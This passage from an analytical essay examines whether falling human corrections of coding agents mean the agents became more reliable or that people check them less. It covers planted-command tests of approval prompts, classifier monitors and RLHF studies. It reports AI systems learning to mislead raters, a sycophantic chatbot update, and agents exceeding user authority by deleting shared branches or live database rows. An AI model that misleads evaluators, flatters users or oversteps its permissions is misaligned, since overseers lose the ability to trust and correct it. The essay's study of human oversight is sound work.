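| Clicks to open parts of the application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 0.29 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 0.52 |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the quality of the AI had no effect. Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate. The difference in time is clear, but the difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance, and the difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline.

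The "falling asleep" description doesn't fit the time recruiters spent very well either. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. The weaker AI made people spend 50% longer, perhaps because its doubtful advice gave them more to think about.

Dell'Acqua also reports that the benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from more experienced recruiters. Their share of correct decisions was about 3 percentage points higher with the weaker AI than that of similar recruiters without AI, and 1 point higher with the better AI. Experience may have helped them find the weaker AI's mistakes, but these differences are small and uncertain.

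Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, while the recruiters who used it were right only about 74% of the time because they overrode it too often. They rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations, and given their accuracy, about 18 of those 26 rejections must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Fewer corrections would have improved the results here, even if the AI had stayed the same and nobody had checked more carefully.

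The same calculation implies that recruiters overrode about 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes, because they followed it only 53% of the time and were still right 75% of the time. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time without help. The paper's definition of "following" may be stricter than it appears, so the estimate of 18 bad rejections may also be wrong.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. He also notes that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the percentages. Dell'Acqua told one group that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates its AI had selected and told the other only that it was "pleased", so the wording may have had some effect.

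No replication of the flight-simulator experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In a related experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the quality of AI suggestions, the workload and the financial incentives in a data-labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, while those who viewed automation favourably relied too much on its suggestions. If people come to view AI more favourably, they may therefore correct it less even if its suggestions haven't improved.

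## Fewer interventions by users of coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the more direct measure, how often users step in while the agent works. It covers Claude Code and agents that customers have built on Anthropic's models. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell 39% between August and December 2025, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

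The success figure makes the fall in interventions stronger evidence that the models became more reliable, because success should have fallen if staff had simply stopped checking. But this holds only if whoever judges success can see the errors that the user missed.

Suppose staff run 100 hard sessions and the agent makes a serious error in 60 of them. They correct 40 of these errors and miss 20. Later, the number of corrections halves.

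| Out of 100 sessions | Agent makes an error | User corrects it | Work is sound at the end | User never corrects the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| The agent errs half as often | 30 | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| Users catch half as many errors | 60 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

An expert who tested the finished work would find that it improved in one case and got worse in the other, but a judge who counted every session without a correction as a success would report the same rise in successes, from 60 to 80, in both cases.

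### How Anthropic judged success

A Claude model sorted the staff's sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each task had succeeded. The February article doesn't list the criteria, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses Claude to develop AI, gives the rule for a similar chart that runs to May 2026. A Claude judge counted a session as successful if the agent "clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without requiring corrections". Under this rule, the success rate can rise because people make fewer corrections, even if the agent is no better. If Anthropic used the same rule in February, its figures for success and for interventions partly measure the same thing.

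Unlike the judge in the table, the real judge can detect a failed test that the user ignored. It will still have difficulty detecting a bug that nobody has triggered yet.

Other studies that judge success from transcripts have the same weakness. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions counted a user's objections as evidence of failure. Baumann and colleagues told their judge, also a Claude model, to weigh the end of a session heavily and to treat a move to a new topic as a good sign. A user who moved on without noticing a bug would therefore improve the score. When two of the researchers rated 90 sessions by hand, they agreed only moderately, so people also find it hard to judge success from a transcript.

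Anthropic's two figures also describe different sessions. The intervention count is an average over all staff sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. If staff started using Claude Code for many small jobs, interventions per session would fall without any change on the hard ones. Anthropic partly addresses this problem in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that staff corrected Claude less and less over a year, including on the most complex and open-ended tasks.

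What Anthropic counted as an intervention is also unclear. Claude Code's customers typically have about four turns per session, where a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it. Anthropic's staff averaged 5.4 interventions per session, so either their sessions were much longer or the count includes more than interruptions, perhaps ordinary follow-up messages. If it includes follow-up messages, interventions would also fall when people wrote more complete instructions at the start.

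Even so, less checking is unlikely to explain everything. Success on the staff's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. For inattention alone to produce that rise, staff would have had to stop objecting in about half of these sessions, and the judge would have had to rate the failed work as successful. Anthropic also runs a test that involves no user. It gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks for a faster version that passes fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

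The models improved a great deal, but it is unknown how much of the fall in interventions this caused. Staff also had less time to check each piece of work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company describes human review as a bottleneck.

### Longer runs without a pause

The February study also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic noted that the rise was smooth across model releases. Better models alone would likely have caused a jump at each release, so growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed.

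This is a fair argument against capability being the only cause, but it doesn't show that capability played a small part. Users may take weeks to find out what a new model can do before they trust it with longer jobs, so a sudden improvement in the model would appear as a gradual rise in the data. (The graph's seven-day averages would only spread a jump over a week.) And if growing trust did contribute, the smooth curve doesn't show whether that trust was justified.

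The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons, neither related to the model's reliability: the number of users doubled, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cited an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledged that this isn't directly comparable with how long an agent runs. A user who knows that half of such tasks will fail also has good reason to supervise the agent.

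### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Among all users of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes these changes to people moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

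People who approve each step can stop a coding agent by refusing permission. Once they turn on auto-approval, they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions may therefore be replacing refusals, and people may be stopping the agent less often in total.

The growing use of auto-approval probably explains part of the increase in interruptions, but not all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose the interruption rate depends only on whether auto-approval is on, and not on experience. For the average to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt about 1% of turns with manual approval and about 21% with auto-approval, which is a very large gap. Baumann and colleagues didn't compare approval settings, but they found interruption rates between 3.5% and 5.2% whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the committed code.

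Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, and longer turns offer more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's expertise study, a prompt led to about 5 actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert session. If the experienced users in the February study had similarly long turns, their interruptions per action may not have risen.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have supervised the agent differently from the start. The graph includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

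Still, interruptions show that some people are paying attention. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just after the agent had finalised a plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its actions. These users had presumably looked at the plan and disliked it. But reading a plan is much quicker than reading the code that follows, and users can spot many reasons to step in without reading any code. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than the developer requested (51%).

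A fall in interventions may therefore be better evidence that agents follow instructions more reliably than that they write fewer subtle bugs. Some interruptions aren't about errors. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were to provide corrections or missing technical context. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

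Outside Anthropic, the number of corrections has not clearly fallen. The open-source developers studied by Baumann and colleagues interrupted Claude Code or objected to its work after about half of all prompts, and this rate stayed fairly steady between January and September 2026. The models improved during this time, but people may have responded by asking for harder things. The trend is only approximate, because many new projects joined the data and a language model identified the objections. That model agreed with human labels 79% of the time, and the definition of an objection included users changing their minds.

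### OpenAI's figures by task length

Comparing tasks of similar difficulty is one way to account for changing tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, does this for coding agents used in the company's research organisation. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need to do them and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several groups. People still often had to intervene, particularly on long tasks. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

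Suppose people intervene in 20% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. If long tasks grow from 10% to 40% of all tasks, the overall intervention rate rises from 24% to 36%, though neither the agent nor the users have changed. Separate rates for short and long tasks would correctly show no change.

Grouping tasks by length doesn't control for how carefully people check, and task lengths are hard to estimate. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of human estimates. The four-to-eight-hour group spans only a factor of two, so if OpenAI's classifier makes errors that large, many tasks would end up in the wrong group.

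OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may exclude the cases that matter most here, where a researcher accepted the result without checking it. The classifier may have had little evidence in those cases, because an outcome is easier to establish if someone ran the code, complained about it or built on it. Leaving out such tasks could make interventions look more common than they are across all tasks, and success too if unchecked work fails more often.

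Baumann and colleagues showed how much missing sessions can affect the average success score. Their data exclude sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, and the remaining sessions averaged 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9, or to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

OpenAI's success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. An intervention may only answer the agent's question, but many of these long tasks probably needed a correction. OpenAI counts those tasks as successes, while *When AI builds itself* would have counted them as failures. OpenAI's approach is more useful for studying human checking because the success rate can change independently of the intervention rate.

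OpenAI's researchers can't have watched everything their agents did. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, so researchers who spent all their time watching one agent at a time would have seen only about a third of the work live. They could inspect the results afterwards, which is quicker.

### How much developers check

METR took a more direct approach in early 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now, by recording developers while they worked. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers on 246 real tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their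 time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code.

The same experiment is a reason to be cautious about developers' self-reports. They believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. They may have been just as wrong about how thoroughly they read. Evidence about how people check today's agents comes mostly from surveys, which also rely on self-reports.

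Sonar's 2026 State of Code survey covered over 1,100 professional developers. Only 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it, although 96% did not fully trust it. Sonar sells software for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that developers need help with verification.

Wu and colleagues' survey is smaller but has more detailed questions about agents. They carefully screened 583 submissions and kept 203. They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the sample doesn't represent developers in general. In August and September 2026, 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Sixty-nine percent said line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

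In response to a stricter question than METR's, only 25% of the 116 people surveyed in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. The answer depended heavily on experience. About half of those with eight or more years of experience said they did, compared with about 10% to 13% of those with up to seven years. METR's developers typically had over a decade of experience, so the fairer comparison is between METR's 75% and about 50%. That gap is weak evidence of a decline in checking, because METR's study had only 16 developers and the questions were worded differently.

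An influx of beginners could therefore lower the average amount of checking. Wu and colleagues found that how much autonomy developers gave agents also depended on the person. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%, leaving most of it unexplained.

Developers who read code carefully can still be lax in supervising what the agent does, such as running commands or opening files with passwords in them. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and there was no sign in the survey that they made up for it with other safeguards.

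Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more casually.

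## Dangerous commands planted in Claude Code approval prompts

Planting an error and seeing whether anyone catches it measures checking more directly than a survey does. Anthropic published a test like this in August 2026 to support its decision to stop asking most Claude Code users for approval before each action.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's requests for approval, called permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The swap changed only the displayed text, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

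Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode's classifier, the automatic check that now replaces most prompts. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

The 13.6% corresponds to the inspection rate times the detection rate in the formula for corrections. Anthropic published no reading times, so we can't tell how many testers approved the command without reading it and how many read it and thought it was fine. Testers approved about six dangerous commands for each one they stopped.

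### Fewer refusals late in a session

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's blocking rate did not change with session length.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous commands, and the share that users refuse falls from 17% to 5%. Corrections drop from 170 to 50, or by about 70%, although the agent is just as dangerous as before. The number of dangerous commands approved rises from 830 to 950, an increase of only 14%, because most were already getting through.

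Longer sessions alone could therefore lower a company's correction rate. If users refuse 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that, and such commands are equally likely at any point, users refuse 17% of them in 50-prompt sessions but only 8% in 200-prompt sessions. Sessions may well get longer as models improve, because better agents can take on longer jobs.

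All this assumes that the long run of prompts caused the drop, which the experiment may not show. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people early and late. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If it inserted the command after a fixed amount of time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be those who clicked through fastest, and they may have been careless from the start.

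The late group was also fairly small. If no group refused the command more than 17% of the time, the overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 28% of the testers, or 300 people, received it after 50 prompts. A 5% refusal rate in that group would mean at most 15 refusals. The 5% is therefore only a rough figure, although chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop unless the group was much smaller than 300.

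### Planting errors to measure checking

Software testers have planted errors since the 1970s. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who borrowed it from wildlife research. Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by releasing marked fish and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. Mills suggested estimating the number of errors in a program the same way, by adding known errors to it.

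Suppose a program contains 80 errors and someone secretly adds 20 more. A tester finds 25 errors, 5 of which were planted. The tester has found a quarter of the planted errors, so the other 20 are probably about a quarter of the real ones, which gives the correct estimate of 80. But the estimate is unstable when the numbers are this small. If 6 of the 25 had been planted, it would have been 63, and with 4 it would have been 105.

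Anthropic avoided this instability by pooling a thousand people. But with one command each, its test can't distinguish a group in which one person in seven catches every dangerous command from a group in which everyone catches one in seven. A team that wants to catch more of them could find the few people who catch everything in the first group and have them do the checking, but choosing different people wouldn't help in the second.

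Airports routinely plant fake threats for screeners to find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that it was a fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

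### Why people miss rare dangers

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original demonstration by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

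One might guess that people simply become worse at seeing the targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found otherwise. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from harmless objects. It made them want much more evidence before they reported a target. (Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the literature may exaggerate the size of this change.)

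If permission prompts work in the same way, many users who approve a dangerous command could have recognised it as dangerous. They would also refuse fewer safe commands by mistake, which would lower the correction count further. The experiments used pictures, not shell commands, so this is only an analogy. But it fits the testers' situation well, because each saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones.

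Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Developers get similar feedback. They approve a command, it runs, and nearly always nothing bad happens.

People refuse far more when dangerous requests are common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, although many of the violations were impossible to see in the prompt. But the volunteers' only task was to judge requests, which concerned email, documents and purchasing, so the difference in how common unsafe requests were may explain only part of the gap.

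In the same experiment, better information helped volunteers refuse unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done refused 67.5% of them, but took a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16. At that pace, answering 50 prompts would take a developer 32 minutes instead of 14.

Planted errors can make people more alert. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. When the psychologists added images with known Ts and pointed out each T, the students found more of the Ts in the remaining images. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were the same kind as the real ones.

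A company that regularly planted obvious file deletions might therefore train its developers to spot them and little else. It would also overestimate how well they catch other errors. Anthropic's testers encountered only one planted command, so the test could not have trained them this way.

### Estimating missed errors from two checkers

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors there are. Two people who check the same work separately can estimate the number without any planted errors. Biologists call this method *capture-recapture*, and Polya applied it to misprints in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976).

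Suppose a book has M misprints. One proofreader notices a share p of them and the other a share q. If what one notices doesn't depend on what the other notices, both will notice about M × p × q. Multiply the two proofreaders' totals and divide by the number that they both found, and p and q cancel out:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Anthropic's experiment can test this method because the true total is known to be 1,053. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

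| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The estimate is 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. (This calculation is the author's, not Anthropic's.) It is only 7% too low, but the error is much larger for the commands that matter most, those that neither the testers nor the classifier stopped. Together they stopped 943 commands, so an estimate of 978 implies that about 35 got past both, when the actual number was 110.

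The estimate is too low because the two checkers weren't independent. The classifier blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused, but only 88% of those that testers approved. A difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in 200. Some commands probably looked more dangerous than others to both the testers and the classifier. Both tend to catch the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The less obvious ones that both miss don't appear in the data.

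The problem can be much worse with two weak checkers. Suppose a program has 200 easy errors and 800 hard ones, and each of two reviewers finds 60% of the easy errors and 5% of the hard ones. Each reviewer finds 160 errors, and both find 74 of the same ones. The formula gives a total of about 346, so the reviewers would conclude that about 100 errors remain when there are really 754.

Real software inspections have the same problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method with actual inspection results and found that they substantially underestimated the total when there were fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections by two people and recommended a version that corrects for small samples. That version also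 gives 978 for Anthropic's counts, because the sample is already large and the correction doesn't account for dependence.

The formula can also overestimate the total number of errors when two reviewers use different techniques, because the errors they find may overlap too little. But where some errors are hard for everyone to find, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

The method is harder to apply to everyday commands, because checkers also raise false alarms. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about 40, in a sample of 10,000 by the company's own staff. If only ten of the 10,000 had been dangerous, most of the actions the classifier blocked would have been harmless, and someone would have had to check them by hand before using the formula. Planted errors don't need this check, because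 it is known from the start which ones are real.

### Differences from real work

Anthropic had an interest in justifying its product change, and it chose what to publish. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of safe actions that the testers refused. That number matters because a checker who blocks everything catches every dangerous command. The earlier test on staff traffic suggests that the classifier doesn't block everything, but there is no such figure for the testers.

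It is also unclear how typical the testers were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but developers in the caption of its chart. They may not all have used coding agents regularly.

A bigger problem is that the testers weren't working on their own code. A tester who noticed that a command would wipe the test machine had little reason to care, and might have approved it to get on with the task. Real users have more to lose, so they may refuse more often. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which would have given them a reason to be careful.

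This problem probably can't explain the whole result. Suppose half of the 910 testers who approved the command noticed the danger but didn't care. Then 57% of all testers would have noticed the danger, and the other 455 would still have missed it, even though Anthropic had chosen the command to be clearly dangerous.

Natural errors are often less obvious than planted ones. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone who knows the project might catch this error when an outsider would not, but someone skimming would probably think the agent was doing what the user asked.

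The prompt can also show no sign of the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributed 31 of them to uninformative approval prompts. The command "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine but runs whatever is in the script, so even a careful reading of the prompt wouldn't reveal a problem.

The classifier may also do worse on Claude's natural errors than on planted commands. When Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what staff wanted, it missed 17%, compared with 11% of the planted commands. With only 52 cases, this difference could easily be due to chance, and Anthropic may have changed the classifier between the two tests. But the 52 cases came from actions that somebody had refused or flagged later, so they probably leave out the errors that are hardest to spot. Anthropic wrote that the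 classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Anthropic also looked for serious harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, which avoids the problem of artificial commands. Its safety system had already flagged these sessions, and a model then rated the harm in each. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

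This supports the experiment's result, but less strongly than it might seem. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with severe harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan that gives some independent support. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When the agent overstepped its authority, a human had usually approved the action explicitly. The exact rate of 13.6% shouldn't be applied to everyday use, but it seems safe to say that approval prompts let a large share of dangerous commands through.

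### Approval rates for commands and plans

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone is very weak evidence of how carefully users check. If 1% of commands are dangerous, a user who refuses all of them and nothing else approves 99% of prompts, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Refusals unrelated to danger could easily hide that one-point difference.

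The earlier article reported an approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3% of prompts. That could be because Claude Code proposed better commands or because users read the prompts less.

The set of prompts may also have changed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, which becomes more common as users gain experience. Commands that run without a prompt don't count towards the 97%.

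Rules that approve some commands automatically can lower a user's approval rate, which makes the user look stricter even though they are checking fewer commands. Suppose a user approves 97 of 100 prompts and then writes a rule that covers 60 of the approved commands. The user now sees 40 prompts and refuses the same 3, so the approval rate drops from 97% to 92.5%.

People don't always write these rules because they trust the agent. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn software makers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

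However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is good evidence that they still pay some attention. They may also find plans easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things agents ask people to approve, and single-line commands as the least.

The gap between 39% and 3% still exaggerates how much more carefully people read plans than commands. A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough to reject it. If users objected to each step of a plan as often as they refuse commands, 3% of the time, and each objection was independent, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 steps. Users may also reject some plans because they have thought of something to add.

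The rejected plans also suggest that developers may have approved some of the commands for reasons other than carelessness. A developer who corrects the plan clears up many of the agent's misunderstandings early, so there is less to refuse later. But this only helps with problems that are visible in the plan. Anthropic's dangerous command appeared only in the permission prompt, so the testers had to catch it there.

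## Reviewers who check but miss the error

Many of the testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment may not have read it. But reviewers who keep reading everything can also start to miss more errors, either because the errors become harder to spot or because the reviewers become worse at spotting them. In both cases, the inspection rate stays the same while the detection rate falls, and corrections fall with it.

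### Training on human approval

Companies train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and the company trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their judgments, because asking people about every answer would be too slow and expensive. The company then repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

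Approval is only a proxy for correct answers, which are what the company usually wants. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 60% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5% even though the model gives no more right answers. The incentive to be right also shrinks, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one now raises the chance of approval by 15 points instead of 40.

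Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real raters. One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another small model wrote short Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each was correct. The students could write their own tests and run the code.

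The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built for this task, and another with a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For programming, they imitated a hurried checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | Raters' judgements that were wrong |
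|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. In programming, the share of wrong programs that raters caught fell from about 70% to 52%, so a team with the same number of wrong programs to review would make 26% fewer corrections.

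The raters put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. They didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

But the raters had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Most people would read about a fifth of that in the time, so the raters had to rely on the model's argument. With more time, they would probably have caught more errors.

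### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage. The reading model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training, their model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

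They then supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that could handle them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did this only for the general reward and didn't repeat the part with human raters.

They also tried the newer model with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose. This did not meet their strict definition of the failure, which requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. But a company that watches only approval will be misled even if accuracy stays flat.

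*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The second point has some merit, since developers often approve a change without reading the rest of the program. But their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard.

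The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading. But it is good evidence that people can work just as hard and miss more errors, because the flaws concern how the model became persuasive, not how the raters responded to it. The programming result is also more reliable. The software truncated about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

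Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were correct, rather than on predicted human approval. Those models became more accurate, and raters accepted their wrong answers far less often. Together with the repaired reading task, this suggests that approval and reliability rise together when models are trained on well-informed checks. A fall in corrections should therefore be stronger evidence of reliability if the company trained its model against thorough tests than if it used quick human ratings.

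Feedback from ordinary users has caused problems in a real product. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites reports that blame such problems on overweighting short-term preferences. Its theoretical explanation is that if raters favour answers that accept the premise of the question, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then amplifies the tendency to agree.

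A developer who misdiagnoses a bug will have little reason to object if the agent agrees. If a company used accepted edits as a training signal, it would be training directly for fewer corrections, so a later fall in corrections would be weaker evidence of reliability. Companies now train for many goals besides human approval, according to the textbook, so it's hard to tell from outside how large this effect is in current coding agents.

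### Developers who learn less with AI

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes *deskilling*, where an expert stops practising and gets worse, from *never-skilling*, where a novice never becomes good. Bainbridge worried about deskilling in 1983. The best experiment on programmers is about something closer to never-skilling.

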